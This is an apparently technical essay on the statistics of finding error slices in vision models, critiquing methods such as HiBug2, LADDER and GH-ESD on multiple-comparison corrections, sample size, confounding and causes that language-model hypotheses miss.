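The smallest pose model has more error slices than there are photographs. ResNet18 classified 71.2% of the bears correctly. If that accuracy applies to the validation images, ResNet18 made about 1,220 mistakes, so HiBug2 reported almost one slice per mistake.

These totals are possible because each photograph belongs to many slices. With one value for each of 46 attributes, a photograph belongs to 15,180 combinations of three. A few dozen difficult photographs with several values in common can therefore produce many error slices. The totals fall as the pose models get larger, but we can't conclude that the tiny model has more than twice as many distinct weaknesses as the small one.

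Removing slices that have lower error rates than their parents can still leave many redundant slices. A parent's error rate is the weighted average of its children's, so whichever attribute the search adds, at least one child has an error rate as high as the parent's or higher. A pair of values with a high error rate can therefore reappear with an irrelevant third value from each of the other 44 attributes, as long as the resulting slices are large enough.

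Redundancy also complicates comparisons between models. Chen and colleagues took the worst tenth of each model's slices and measured how many the models had in common. The average overlap was 86% for the detectors, 73% for the pose models and 31% for the bear classifiers. They concluded that detection errors come mainly from the difficulty of the task, while classification errors depend more on the training data. But a few difficult photographs that appear in hundreds of slices could also account for much of the overlap. The classifiers were also more varied, since ResNet18 had trained on 500 images of each kind of bear, while CLIP and BLIP had no task-specific training.

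One way to shorten the list is to report a slice only if no broader slice qualifies, as Chung and colleagues did for tabular data. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this can hide the slices with the largest errors. For the teddy bears, this rule would remove "white, nothing, grass", where the model is always wrong, and still leave three overlapping pairs.

A developer could instead report one slice, set its photographs aside and recalculate the rest. Setting aside "white, nothing" first leaves only two errors, both in "brown, item, indoors", so the five slices reduce to two. The order matters because starting with the slice that has the highest error rate, "white, nothing, grass", would leave behind one error from the same failure and suggest that grass was part of the cause. The brown slice has only two errors in four photographs, so it could easily be a chance result, and a longer search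 produces more results like it.

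## Testing whether a slice's error is really higher

If the model's error rate on brown bears holding an item indoors were the same as its overall rate of 30%, it would still get two or more of four photographs wrong about 35% of the time. The slice nevertheless meets HiBug2's margin.

The margins in use ignore the size of the slice. Chen and colleagues let HiBug flag any slice with accuracy below the overall figure, and HiBug2 flags any slice at least 20 percentage points below it. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have a language model suggest causes of error from captions or medical reports. They count a slice if its error rate is at least 10% above the rate for its class. The table shows how often ten images with no special weakness would meet each margin by luck, if the model errs on 22% of images overall and in every class. (It reads LADDER's 10% as ten percentage points.)

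| Method | Errors needed in ten images | Chance with no weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HiBug | 3 | 38% |
| LADDER | 4 | 16% |
| HiBug2 | 5 | 4.8% |

An error rate of 22% matches the 78% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for their bear classifier on test images before retraining. Using the 71.2% accuracy they report elsewhere raises HiBug2's figure to 13%.

Even at a rate of 4.8%, a search of 20,000 ten-image slices would flag about 960 as error slices if the model had no weakness on any of them. HiBug2's total of 1,086 error slices for the bear classifier therefore means little unless we know how many slices it searched and how large they were.

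### A test for one slice

An exact binomial test starts by assuming that the model errs on the slice's images at the overall rate *E*. If the slice has *n* images, the chance of *x* or more errors is

*P = Σ C(n, j) · E^j · (1 − E)^(n − j)*, summed over *j* from *x* to *n*.

Suppose the model gets seven of ten images wrong and *E* is 22%. The chance of exactly seven errors is 0.00142, and eight, nine or ten errors add another 0.00016, so *P* is about 0.0016. This is a p-value, the chance of seeing at least seven errors if the slice has no weakness, which differs from the chance that the slice has no weakness.

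The binomial test treats the overall error rate as known, although the slice's own errors contributed to it. Fisher's exact test avoids this by comparing the slice with the rest of the images. If *N* images contain *K* errors, the chance that *n* images drawn at random include *x* or more of them is

*P = Σ C(K, j) · C(N − K, n − j) / C(N, n)*, summed over *j* from *x* to the smaller of *n* and *K*.

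This gives 34% for the brown bears. It gives 1.4% for the white teddy bears that hold nothing, which have four errors in five photographs, whereas the binomial test gives 3.1%. The two tests give nearly the same result when the slice is a small part of a large dataset.

Some models are scored by a quantity such as log loss instead of right or wrong. For these, Chung and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the slice *S* and the remaining data *R* to differ in size and spread:

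*t = (μ_S − μ_R) / √(σ²_S / |S| + σ²_R / |R|)*.

Here *μ* is the average loss and *σ²* the variance of the individual losses. A large *t* means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but *t* also grows with the number of images. In a slice of 10,000 images, an error rate of 23% instead of 22% has a p-value of about 0.008, though few developers would care about one percentage point. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size,

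*φ = √2 · (μ_S − μ_R) / √(σ²_S + σ²_R)*,

which does not grow with the number of images. By the rule of thumb they cite, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In their census data, even people with doctorates, whose average loss was far above the overall figure, had an effect size of only 0.33, because losses varied so much within each group.

A confidence interval shows both a slice's estimated error rate and how uncertain that estimate is. For seven errors in ten images, the exact 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. If the true error rate were 35%, seven or more errors would occur about 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of seven or fewer errors if the true rate were 93%. With 35 errors in 50 images, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to 55% to 82%. A slice with five errors in ten, which just meets HiBug2's threshold, has an interval from 19% to 81%, which includes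 the overall error rate of 22%.

All these calculations treat the images as independent. Twenty consecutive frames of one pedestrian are closer to one observation than to twenty, so a developer with video data should count scenes instead of frames, or keep the frames from each scene together.

### Correcting for a long search

Chung and colleagues point out that eight tests with a 5% false alarm rate have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 100 independent tests, the chance is over 99%.

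The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. For 100 slices, each p-value must be at most 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. A slice with seven errors in ten has a p-value of 0.0016 and fails this test, while one with eight errors passes. In the teddy bear example, the search counted 25 slices, so the limit is 0.002. Even the slice of white bears that hold nothing fails, because twenty photographs are too few to distinguish that pattern from luck.

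In longer searches, the limit can become impossible to meet. A 72-attribute list has 1.6 million possible combinations of three values, which lowers the corrected limit to 0.00000003. A slice of ten images can't meet that limit even if the model gets all ten wrong. This correction controls the chance of even one false finding, which may be stricter than a developer needs. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) describes the Bonferroni correction as very conservative, with a high rate of missed effects.

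The usual alternative is to control the false discovery rate. For subgroups of people in an experiment, *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (2021) defines this as the expected proportion of falsely identified subgroups. For error slices, it is the expected share of reported slices that are not real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level, such as 5%:

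1. Sort the p-values of all *m* slices from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th p-value the limit *0.05 · k / m*.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report that slice and every slice before it.

Suppose 100 slices of ten images have the following results. (The numbers of slices are invented.)

| Errors in ten | Slices | p-value | Rank of the last one | Limit at that rank |
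|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.00016 | 2 | 0.0010 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0016 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.010 | 8 | 0.0040 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.048 | 14 | 0.0070 |
| 4 or fewer | 86 | 0.16 or more | 100 | 0.0500 |

HiBug2's margin would select 14 slices, Benjamini–Hochberg five and Bonferroni two. How strict the test should be depends on its purpose. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on clinical trials, recommends controlling the false discovery rate when exploring many candidates and the chance of any false finding when confirming a claim. A developer looking for weaknesses to investigate can tolerate a few false leads, but someone claiming that a product fails a particular group of people needs to meet the stricter standard.

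Both corrections require the total number of tests, which an investigator who keeps adding slices may not know. Chung and colleagues instead use alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each finding. This limits the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings. They stake the whole budget on every test because they examine large slices first and expect most real weaknesses to appear early. An early test that finds nothing can therefore leave little for later tests.

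A slice can also pass a test corrected for multiple comparisons when only some of its images are affected. *Interactive identification* notes that a subgroup can count as a correct finding even when many of its members have no effect. For example, "white teddy bears" could pass only because the model makes more errors on white bears that hold nothing.

### Shuffling errors when slices overlap

Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. Slices overlap heavily, and their tests can be related in more complicated ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, but it divides each limit by *1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m*, which is about 5.2 for 100 tests. In the table above, only the two slices with eight errors would pass these stricter limits.

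A developer can avoid this penalty by using the actual overlaps:

1. Keep every image's tags fixed, and shuffle which images count as errors.
2. Compute the p-value of every slice again, and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. For each real slice, find how often the smallest p-value from a shuffle was at least as small as the slice's own.

If this happened in 30 of 1,000 shuffles, the corrected p-value is (30 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.03. Adding one prevents a p-value of zero, which would be too strong a claim from a finite number of shuffles. Two attributes that select the same images produce the same result in every shuffle, so a duplicate doesn't change the corrected p-values. HiBug2's search depends only on slice sizes, so the list of slices stays the same and only the errors need recounting after each shuffle. The final list must include slices that HiBug2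 would remove for doing better than their parents, because that removal depends on the errors.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) compares each slice with 1,000 random subsets that have the same number of rows and the same balance of classes. The slice's p-value is the share of subsets that do at least as badly. The method then applies Benjamini–Yekutieli to the slices' p-values. It does not add one to the count of subsets, so a p-value can be zero. With 1,000 subsets, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, so only a p-value of zero can meet the strictest limit for 100 slices, which is about 0.0001.

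### How many images a slice needs

A strict test can miss real weaknesses. Its power is the chance that it detects a weakness of a given size. The table again uses an overall error rate of 22%. The last two columns give the power for a slice with a true error rate of 42%, first for a single test at the 5% significance level and then with a Bonferroni correction for 100 slices.

| Images in the slice | No weakness but meets HiBug2's margin | Real weakness found, one test | Real weakness found, 100 tests |
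|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 42% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 48% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 99% | 87% |

HiBug2's minimum of ten images is therefore too low for a long search. With only ten images, the developer must either accept many false findings or miss nearly all the real ones. With 100 images, even the corrected test works fairly well. A rare slice that the test doesn't flag may still have a higher error rate, so "not enough images" is a better label than "no problem".

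A search that doesn't favor larger slices can return mostly small ones that fail a significance test. Siegl and colleagues ran such a search on five tabular datasets, requiring at least 20 rows per slice. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The five worst slices on each dataset averaged 22 to 29 rows, and only one of the 25 passed the significance test.

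They then favoured slices that were larger, had balanced classes and did worse than their parents. On a census dataset of nearly 200,000 people, 99 of the top 100 slices passed, but none of the 41 slices from a dataset of 690 credit card applications did. Results for the larger slices were less extreme, but a developer could be more confident that they were real.

### Why the worst slices improve on new images

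A slice can rank among the worst because the model is really weaker on that kind of image, because the sample happened to include unusually hard images, or both. If chance raised the measured error, the error will usually be lower on new images, though any real weakness will remain.

Suppose 1,000 slices have ten images each. The true error rate is 22% in 900 of them and 42% in the other 100. HiBug2's rule would select about 43 of the 900 and 42 of the 100. The selected slices would have an average error rate of 55% on the validation set but only 32% on new images. About two-thirds of their apparent excess over the normal 22% would disappear, even though about half of the selected slices do have a higher true error rate.

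Chen and colleagues tested HiBug's slices on images outside the training and validation sets. They grouped the slices by how far their validation accuracy fell below the model's overall accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points below overall accuracy the model scored on new images that matched those slices.

| Shortfall in validation | Lipstick | Retail products | ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
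| Any | 6.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| At least 10 points | 8.8 | 18.8 | 5.0 |
| At least 20 points | 10.3 | 23.9 | 9.9 |

If the slices had done worse in validation only by chance, their gaps on new images would have been close to zero. So the slices as a group contain real weaknesses, and those that did worse in validation also did worse on new images. But for lipstick and ImageNet10, a shortfall of at least 20 points in validation shrank to about ten. The retail slices kept a larger shortfall, but their average in validation may have been well above 20 points, so it may have shrunk too. These averages also can't show which individual slices reflect real weaknesses.

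The simplest remedy is to use one set of images for the search and another for confirmation. The investigator lists the worst slices from the first set, say 20, and tests only those on the second. The Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less for each, even if the search examined thousands of slices. The error rates from the second set also give fairer estimates of how serious the weaknesses are, provided the investigator reports all 20 and not just the worst. Siegl and colleagues use this split, and *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* similarly advises keeping the testing errors of different stages separate.

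Splitting the data leaves fewer images in each part, which is a serious problem for rare slices. Labelling extra images only for the suspected slices can be cheaper than labelling a whole new test set. A second sample doesn't correct the tagger's errors if it makes the same mistakes on both sets.

### Testing whether errors rise with the score

Instead of a fixed error margin, *GH-ESD* uses a test for a trend in errors as the tagger's graded score rises. The test has five steps:

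1. Drop everything with a score of 0.5 or below.
2. Sort the remaining objects by score.
3. Move a window along the sorted list, ignoring any window with fewer than about five objects.
4. Fit a straight line to error against score in each window.
5. Keep the description if the steepest upward slope is greater than 0.2.

A slope of 0.2 means that the error rate rises by two percentage points when the score rises by 0.1. At that slope, the error rate rises by only ten points as the score goes from 0.5 to the maximum of 1. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", the largest slope was 1.32.

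In the Apple team's examples, the test accepted dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close. It rejected very distant cars because their errors did not rise consistently with the score, and there were too few cars severely hidden by trees to reach a conclusion.

This test is weak because it takes the largest slope from many windows. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model errs only on the last. That one error makes the slope 20, a hundred times the threshold. If errors occur at random on 22% of objects, a window like this has a 28% chance of passing. With ten separate windows, the chance that at least one passes is 96%.

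Slopes like 1.32 suggest that the team's windows usually cover more objects or a wider range of scores than this. But even with 50 objects spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the slope's standard error would be about 0.4, twice the threshold. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 800 objects. The team argues that false matches do not produce a stable upward slope, but choosing the largest slope does not test for stability. A developer could shuffle the errors among the objects many times, recompute the largest slope each time, and keep a description only if its real slope is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

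The test can also reject a real weakness. Suppose the model errs on 40% of hooded cyclists and 10% of others, and every hood is obvious enough to score above 0.95. The test drops the low-scoring cyclists, so it compares hooded cyclists only with each other, and their error rate may not rise as the score goes from 0.95 to 1. An ordinary comparison of the two groups would find the gap easily.

The team also tried Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, whatever the shape of the increase. This version uses several scales and requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. Requiring a p-value is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.5 is hard to reach when each result is only right or wrong. If the model errs on fewer than about 9% of the objects, the correlation cannot reach 0.5 even when all the errors have the highest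 scores. An accurate model could therefore have a serious weakness that this test would never detect.

On the team's benchmark, the slope test had an F1 score of 0.77 and the Spearman test 0.78. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted slices that match a known failure) and recall (the share of known failures found). The slope test improved F1 by an average of 3.7% over a simple error margin and was less sensitive to the choice of threshold. The Spearman results stayed stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

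Those scores are weak evidence of protection against chance findings, because the benchmark replaces the model's predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the expert-defined error slices. This removes most of the scattered errors that could create a false slice in ordinary use.

### Rare cases and spurious correlations

After HiBug finds a slice, Chen and colleagues try to explain the slice's errors. They classify a slice as a rare case if it has a high error rate in the validation set and rarely appears in the training set. To identify a spurious correlation, a misleading association that the model has learned, they compute how often the model gives a certain answer for images with a certain attribute value. The user chooses the threshold for this conditional probability.

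They tested both checks on the benchmark from Domino, where each problem has a known cause. For the correlations, they used only problems where the feature's correlation with the model's answers was above a threshold.

| Check | Problems | Found the name or a synonym | Found it under a looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, threshold 0.7 | 457 | 72.6% | 84.9% |
| Correlation, threshold 0.8 | 352 | 64.2% | 77.8% |
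| Rare case | 99 | 66.6% | 80.8% |

For correlations, the looser standard accepts another value of the same attribute, such as "female" for "male". For rare cases, it accepts a narrower example, such as "latte" for "coffee". The results show that HiBug often finds a known cause, but they don't include a count of the wrong causes it might report alongside the right one.

The correlation check is likely to identify wrong causes because it can flag a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset wear lipstick. A perfect classifier that uses only the lips still predicts "lipstick" for 80% of women, which exceeds a threshold of 0.7. To test for a spurious correlation, the developer should compare groups of images that have the same correct answer. If the model predicts "lipstick" for 30% of women without lipstick but only 2% of men without it, gender or something associated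 with gender is affecting the predictions.

A value that is rare in training is usually rare in validation too, so the rare-case check relies on an especially noisy error rate. A slice can also be a rare case and reflect a misleading association at the same time. For example, if nearly all the women in the training set wear lipstick, women without it are rare because of that correlation.

### Adjusting for class and other attributes

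A slice can have a higher error rate just because a larger share of its images come from a difficult class. Suppose a model that detects whether cyclists are wearing helmets misclassifies 25% of bareheaded cyclists and 5% of helmeted ones, regardless of location. In parks, 80% of cyclists are bareheaded, compared with 40% elsewhere. The model then misclassifies 21% of cyclists in parks and 13% elsewhere, although being in a park doesn't change the error rate for either class. Testing more photographs would make this misleading difference more statistically significant.

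Comparing images of the same class removes this effect, and Ghosh and colleagues define error slices this way. Among X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, their classifier was right about 98% of the time for patients with a chest drain and 31% for patients without one. A different mix of healthy and sick patients can't explain that gap.

Even when images are compared within one class, a second attribute can cause the difference in error. Suppose the helmet model errs on 30% of cyclists at night and 10% in daylight, whether or not they wear a reflective vest. If vests are more common at night, the model will have a higher error rate on cyclists who wear them, even though the vests don't affect its errors.

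| Time | With a vest: photographs | With a vest: errors | Without: photographs | Without: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 600 | 180 (30%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Daylight | 400 | 40 (10%) | 8,100 | 810 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 9,000 | 1,080 (12%) |

Judged by the totals alone, vests seem to raise the error rate by ten points. Stratifying means comparing the groups separately at night and in daylight, which makes the difference disappear. To summarise several such comparisons, a developer can calculate the error rate expected from the slice's mix of conditions:

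*expected error = Σ (share of the slice in condition k) · (error rate outside the slice in condition k)*.

For vests, this is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, exactly the observed rate. The same idea works with the shuffling test. The developer shuffles errors separately among night photographs and among daylight photographs, so every shuffle preserves the higher error rate at night.

Stratifying by many attributes leaves too few images in each group. Logistic regression can adjust for several attributes at once:

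*log(e / (1 − e)) = b₀ + b₁ · vest + b₂ · night + b₃ · bareheaded*.

Here *e* is the probability of an error, and each attribute is 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the model includes only vests, the odds of an error appear to be 2.1 times as high with a vest. Adding night to the model reduces that ratio to 1, while the ratio for night is 3.9. These calculations omit *b₃* because the example doesn't vary by class. To detect a weakness that occurs only when both attributes are present, the developer must also add a combined term, such as *night × vest*.

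Adjustment works only if the attributes occur separately in some images. If every cyclist with a vest appeared at night and every cyclist without one in daylight, no calculation could separate the effect of the vest from the effect of darkness. Wrong tags also weaken the adjustment, because night photographs tagged as daylight mix some of the effect of darkness into the daylight group.

Adjusting for too much can hide a real cause. If hoods cause errors by covering the hairline, adding "hairline hidden" to the regression may make the effect of hoods disappear, even though hoods still cause the errors. Neither stratification nor regression can adjust for an attribute that nobody has tagged.

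## Causes of error the language model does not propose

So far, every test has concerned an attribute that somebody had listed. A model can also fail for a reason nobody listed, and better tags or stricter tests won't reveal it.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 photographs used to test a helmet classifier come from a traffic camera with a scratched cover. The scratch leaves a pale arc above people's heads, which the model often mistakes for a helmet. The model errs on 40% of this camera's photographs and on 10% of the others, or 11.5% overall. (The example is invented.)

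### Five conditions for finding a cause

A hypothesis-first search finds the scratch only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **Someone proposes it.** A list that covers headwear, weather and lighting says nothing about marks on the camera.
2. **The list has a suitable value for it.** "Image quality: poor" would include the scratch, but also blur, noise and rain, which would dilute its effect.
3. **The tagger recognises it.** A vision-language model may overlook a faint arc or take it for part of a lamp post.
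4. **It occurs often enough.** If the validation set had only eight photographs from this camera, HiBug2 would drop the slice.
5. **The slice passes the test.** After a correction for thousands of other slices, a real gap may no longer count as significant.

If each of the search's five steps keeps 80% of the causes that reach it, the search finds 0.8⁵, or 33%, of all the causes. A perfect tagger would raise that to only 41%.

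When the language model never proposes a cause, the loss is the hardest to notice because nothing in the results points to it. Causes lost at later steps usually leave some evidence, such as a tag with low precision or a slice with too few images.

### What a clean report shows

Suppose the list omits the scratch, and the scratched camera's photographs resemble the others in every listed attribute. About 5% of the images in each listed slice then come from that camera, so each slice has an expected error rate of

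*0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%*,

the same as the overall rate. The report would be clean even with perfect tags and a million photographs, although one camera accounts for 200 of the model's 1,150 errors.

A clean report therefore means only that the search found no large gap in error for the listed values that the tagger recognised and that had enough images. To keep readers from concluding more than this, a developer can publish the full list of attributes and mark which values had too few images or unreliable tags.

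An unlisted cause can show up if it is correlated with a listed attribute. The scratched camera never moves, so suppose 90% of its photographs have a building behind the cyclist's head, compared with 20% of the others. The "building" slice then has 2,350 photographs and 370 errors, an error rate of 15.7%. That falls well short of HiBug2's 20-point margin, but a significance test would flag it. The developer would then have a real lead, though the name "building" would be misleading because the cause is the scratched camera.

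Something similar happened on the benchmark in *GH-ESD*. The table compares some of the failures experts had described with the method's best-matching hypothesis for each.

| Failure described by experts | Best-matching hypothesis | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a car missed | out of focus person | 0.9 |
| Outline of a partly hidden airplane too large | airplanes with custom paint jobs | 0.9 |
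| Apple logo outlined as an apple | partially occluded apple | 0.7 |
| Car with open doors detected as a truck | freight cars that look like a truck | 0.4 |
| Stroller detected as a bicycle | folding bicycle | 0.2 |
| Surfboard on land missed | none | 0.0 |

The top three hypotheses found mostly the right images but gave the wrong reason for the errors. People behind a car window may well look out of focus, but a developer who trusted the description would collect blurred photographs of pedestrians instead of photographs of people in cars. The scores also overstate how well the method works, because the team had removed all errors outside the experts' slices, leaving people in cars as the only kind of missed person in the benchmark.

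### Where the proposals fall short

A language model's suggestions depend on what people have written, and people have written more about why cameras miss pedestrians at night than about why a classifier misjudges one factory's welds. HiBug acknowledges that its lists of attributes can have gaps. These seem most likely for uncommon tasks.

Text from the field, such as radiology reports, can help. Ghosh and colleagues tried LADDER with descriptions written by vision-language models. For ordinary photographs, these descriptions worked about as well as captions. For chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions from two models built for X-rays. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may have narrowed, but a factory with no written reports has nothing comparable to radiology reports.

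Relations between objects are easy to miss because a list of attributes tends to record objects one at a time. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow box and a red box to every image in a set of bird photographs. In 95% of the training images for one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one. In the other class, the positions were random. The classifier learned to rely on the positions and did worse on images that lacked the pattern. Since every image contains both boxes, the attributes "yellow box: present" and "red box: present" put all the images in one slice and don't separate those that lack the pattern from the rest.

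LADDER's top hypothesis was the "relative positioning of red and yellow box". But for this test, Ghosh and colleagues had generated detailed captions that described the boxes and their position relative to the bird. The result shows that a language model can pick out a relation from text that describes it, but an ordinary caption might mention only the bird.

Other causes may not be visible in the image. Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, whose header records technical details. Ghosh and colleagues studied a classifier that detects breast cancer in mammograms. They gave a language model the header fields and patient records of correctly classified cancer patients, asked it for possible biases, and checked its suggestions against the recorded values, without a tagger. Accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. It also differed by ten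 points between "Monochrome 1" and "Monochrome 2", two conventions for whether a low pixel value means white or black.

The second finding is weak. The dataset has 486 patients with cancer, so a validation set of a fifth of the data would have about 97. If they were split evenly between the two formats and accuracy was around 75%, the standard error of the accuracy gap would be about nine points. The format may also depend on the machine or the hospital. The language model contributed little here, because the published example has only 13 fields per patient and a program such as SliceLine could test them all.

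Finally, some errors come from incidental features of a single dataset. Waterbirds, a common benchmark, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. When Ghosh and colleagues looked for text associated with correct answers on land birds, all five sentences they show mentioned a bamboo forest. Someone listing attributes for bird photographs might suggest forests but would have little reason to suggest bamboo.

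Tests on benchmarks whose biases are already known can overstate how well a language model proposes causes of error. For Waterbirds, the Apple team's prompt included the fact that the dataset's makers had moved the birds onto different backgrounds. Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "water", "gender" and "tube" out of their prompts, but researchers had already published a great deal about chest drains in X-rays and backgrounds in Waterbirds. A language model may have learned these examples in training, which wouldn't help it find a new accidental correlation in a private dataset.

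### When general expectations should work

A language model's general knowledge should be most useful when the task itself causes the failures. Chen and colleagues found some overlap between different models' worst slices, which gives some support for this. The overlap was 86% for detectors, 73% for pose models and 31% for bear classifiers. Random choices would give about 10% if these figures are averages over pairs of models.

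When several detectors fail on the same slices, the cause is unlikely to be specific to one of them. Small, hidden or badly lit objects are hard for any detector, and a language model can list such difficulties without knowing which detector is being tested. When classifiers fail on different slices, the errors depend more on what each classifier learned. The task description is the same for all three classifiers, so it can't explain why one confuses white teddy bears with polar bears and another doesn't.

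The 86% figure is fairly convincing because the detectors have different designs. The figures for the pose models and the bear classifiers are weaker evidence, because the pose models share one design and the bear classifiers were trained on very different data.

A high overlap can also come from shared training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers with two designs and several kinds of pretraining on the same datasets, and found similar biases in all of them. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds relied on oceans and bamboo forests, and those trained on chest X-rays relied on chest drains. Comparing those classifiers would show shared failures that came from the data. To separate the two explanations, a developer would need to compare models trained on different datasets.

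The 86% doesn't estimate coverage either, because Chen and colleagues could compare only slices built from HiBug2's own attributes. If all four detectors also failed for a reason outside those attributes, the comparison wouldn't show it.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that unexpected causes are harder to find. Li and colleagues built 130 object recognisers, each of which gave a lower score when a chosen attribute was absent. They then tested whether a program driven by a language model could identify the attribute. Some recognisers followed familiar associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a woman wore the apron, while others reversed such associations. The program's explanations predicted the behaviour of the reversed recognisers less accurately,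 although they improved over several rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's prior expectations probably explain the difference. The image generator used in the tests may also have been worse at producing unusual combinations.

A language model's general list of attributes is a reasonable start for a detector of pedestrians or cars, where most errors come from poor visibility. It is much less adequate for a classifier trained on images from one hospital or company. The developer of such a classifier should add to the list whatever is known about how people collected the data, such as which cameras they used and which sites supplied each class.

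### LADDER: letting the errors choose the text

LADDER, by Ghosh and colleagues, relies less on expectations because it uses the vision model's errors to select the text given to the language model. It works on one class at a time, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung.

It first converts the classifier's internal representation of each image into the embedding space of a vision-language model, so that images and sentences are comparable. The conversion is a linear map that the researchers fit on the training images. If *z(x)* is the converted embedding of image *x*, LADDER computes

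*Δ = (mean of z(x) over correctly classified images) − (mean of z(x) over misclassified images)*.

It then scores every sentence *t* in a collection of captions or reports by

*score(t) = Δ · w(t)*,

where *w(t)* is the sentence's embedding. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A high score means that the sentence points in the direction in which correct images differ from misclassified ones.

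Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which roughly represent chest drains, fluid and heart size. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none has such a clear meaning.) If the correctly classified images average (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) and the misclassified ones average (0.1, 0.4, 0.4), then *Δ* is (0.7, 0.1, 0).

| Sentence | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two chest tubes are in place | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.65 |
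| There is a little fluid at the base | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.16 |
| The heart is enlarged | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.01 |

LADDER passes the highest-scoring sentences to a language model, 100 for medical images and 200 for ordinary photographs. The language model proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, without seeing any images, and writes five test sentences for each attribute. LADDER averages the embeddings of the five sentences and compares every image with the average. Images whose similarity is below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if the classifier does clearly worse on them.

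For collapsed lungs, the top sentences in the real experiment mentioned chest tubes and drained fluid. The hypotheses included chest tubes, the size of the collapse, and "loculated" collapses, in which the air is trapped in pockets. Accuracy fell to 31% on the slice without chest tubes.

LADDER looks for attributes that correctly classified images have and misclassified images lack, so it can miss a cause that is more common among the errors, such as the scratch on the camera. Any sentence about scratches would rank near the bottom, and captions of clean photographs don't include "no scratch". A developer could fix part of this by also reading the lowest-scoring sentences.

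Averaging can hide causes too. If a classifier fails on both very dark and very bright photographs, the two effects may cancel out in *Δ*. Rare causes also have little influence on *Δ*. The scratched camera supplied 17.4% of the errors and 3.4% of the correct answers, so *Δ* includes only 14% of the scratch's full effect on an embedding. If the camera had supplied only 50 of the 10,000 photographs, *Δ* would include 1.6%.

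LADDER also depends on what the text mentions, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. The text can describe images other than those being tested, and for the chest X-rays it came from a different collection of radiology reports. But radiologists have less reason to write about a mark on the detector than about a chest drain, which matters for treatment.

The text for mammograms was even narrower. LADDER searched sentences made from templates that a radiologist had helped write. The templates covered about ten kinds of finding, such as masses, calcifications and skin thickening. They amount to a predefined set of attributes, which Ghosh and colleagues criticise other methods for relying on. The set includes calcifications, the shortcut the researchers already expected the classifiers to use.

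### GH-ESD: adding hypotheses from captions

*GH-ESD* supplements the language model's general knowledge with captions of objects in a sample of the dataset's images. Each caption must focus on one broad attribute that the language model has already named, such as occlusion. A language model then extracts the attribute's value from each caption, such as "by person" or "by car", or answers "none" if the caption is irrelevant. It removes duplicates, groups the remaining values and rewrites them as phrases, such as "a bicycle hidden by a car".

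The team measured what each source contributed to precision at 10 on the detection part of its benchmark.

| Source of hypotheses | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 0.62 |
| Captions only | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.73 |

The two sources shared 14% of their patterns, so the captions seem to add something that general knowledge missed, although the team doesn't explain how it measured the overlap. The gain of 0.11 amounts to about 23 more correct images out of the 210 scored (ten for each of 21 failures). The benchmark scores each failure by its best-matching hypothesis, so adding hypotheses should rarely lower the result. These figures don't show how many useless hypotheses the captions also added.

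The 0.21 figure does not represent data-first discovery in general, because the language model had chosen the attributes that guided the captions. The captions could add new values for those attributes but were unlikely to reveal a new attribute. For example, a caption guided by "occlusion" or "lighting" has no obvious place to mention the scratched camera's pale arc. The team also sampled images without favouring the errors, so a sample of 200 would have a 13% chance of containing no examples of a condition that affects 1% of images.

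A fairer test of the data would let a model caption the errors without a list of attributes. The team guided its captions because unguided ones vary too much and add noise. That is reasonable for a practical tool, but it means the language model influences both sources. The team warns that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

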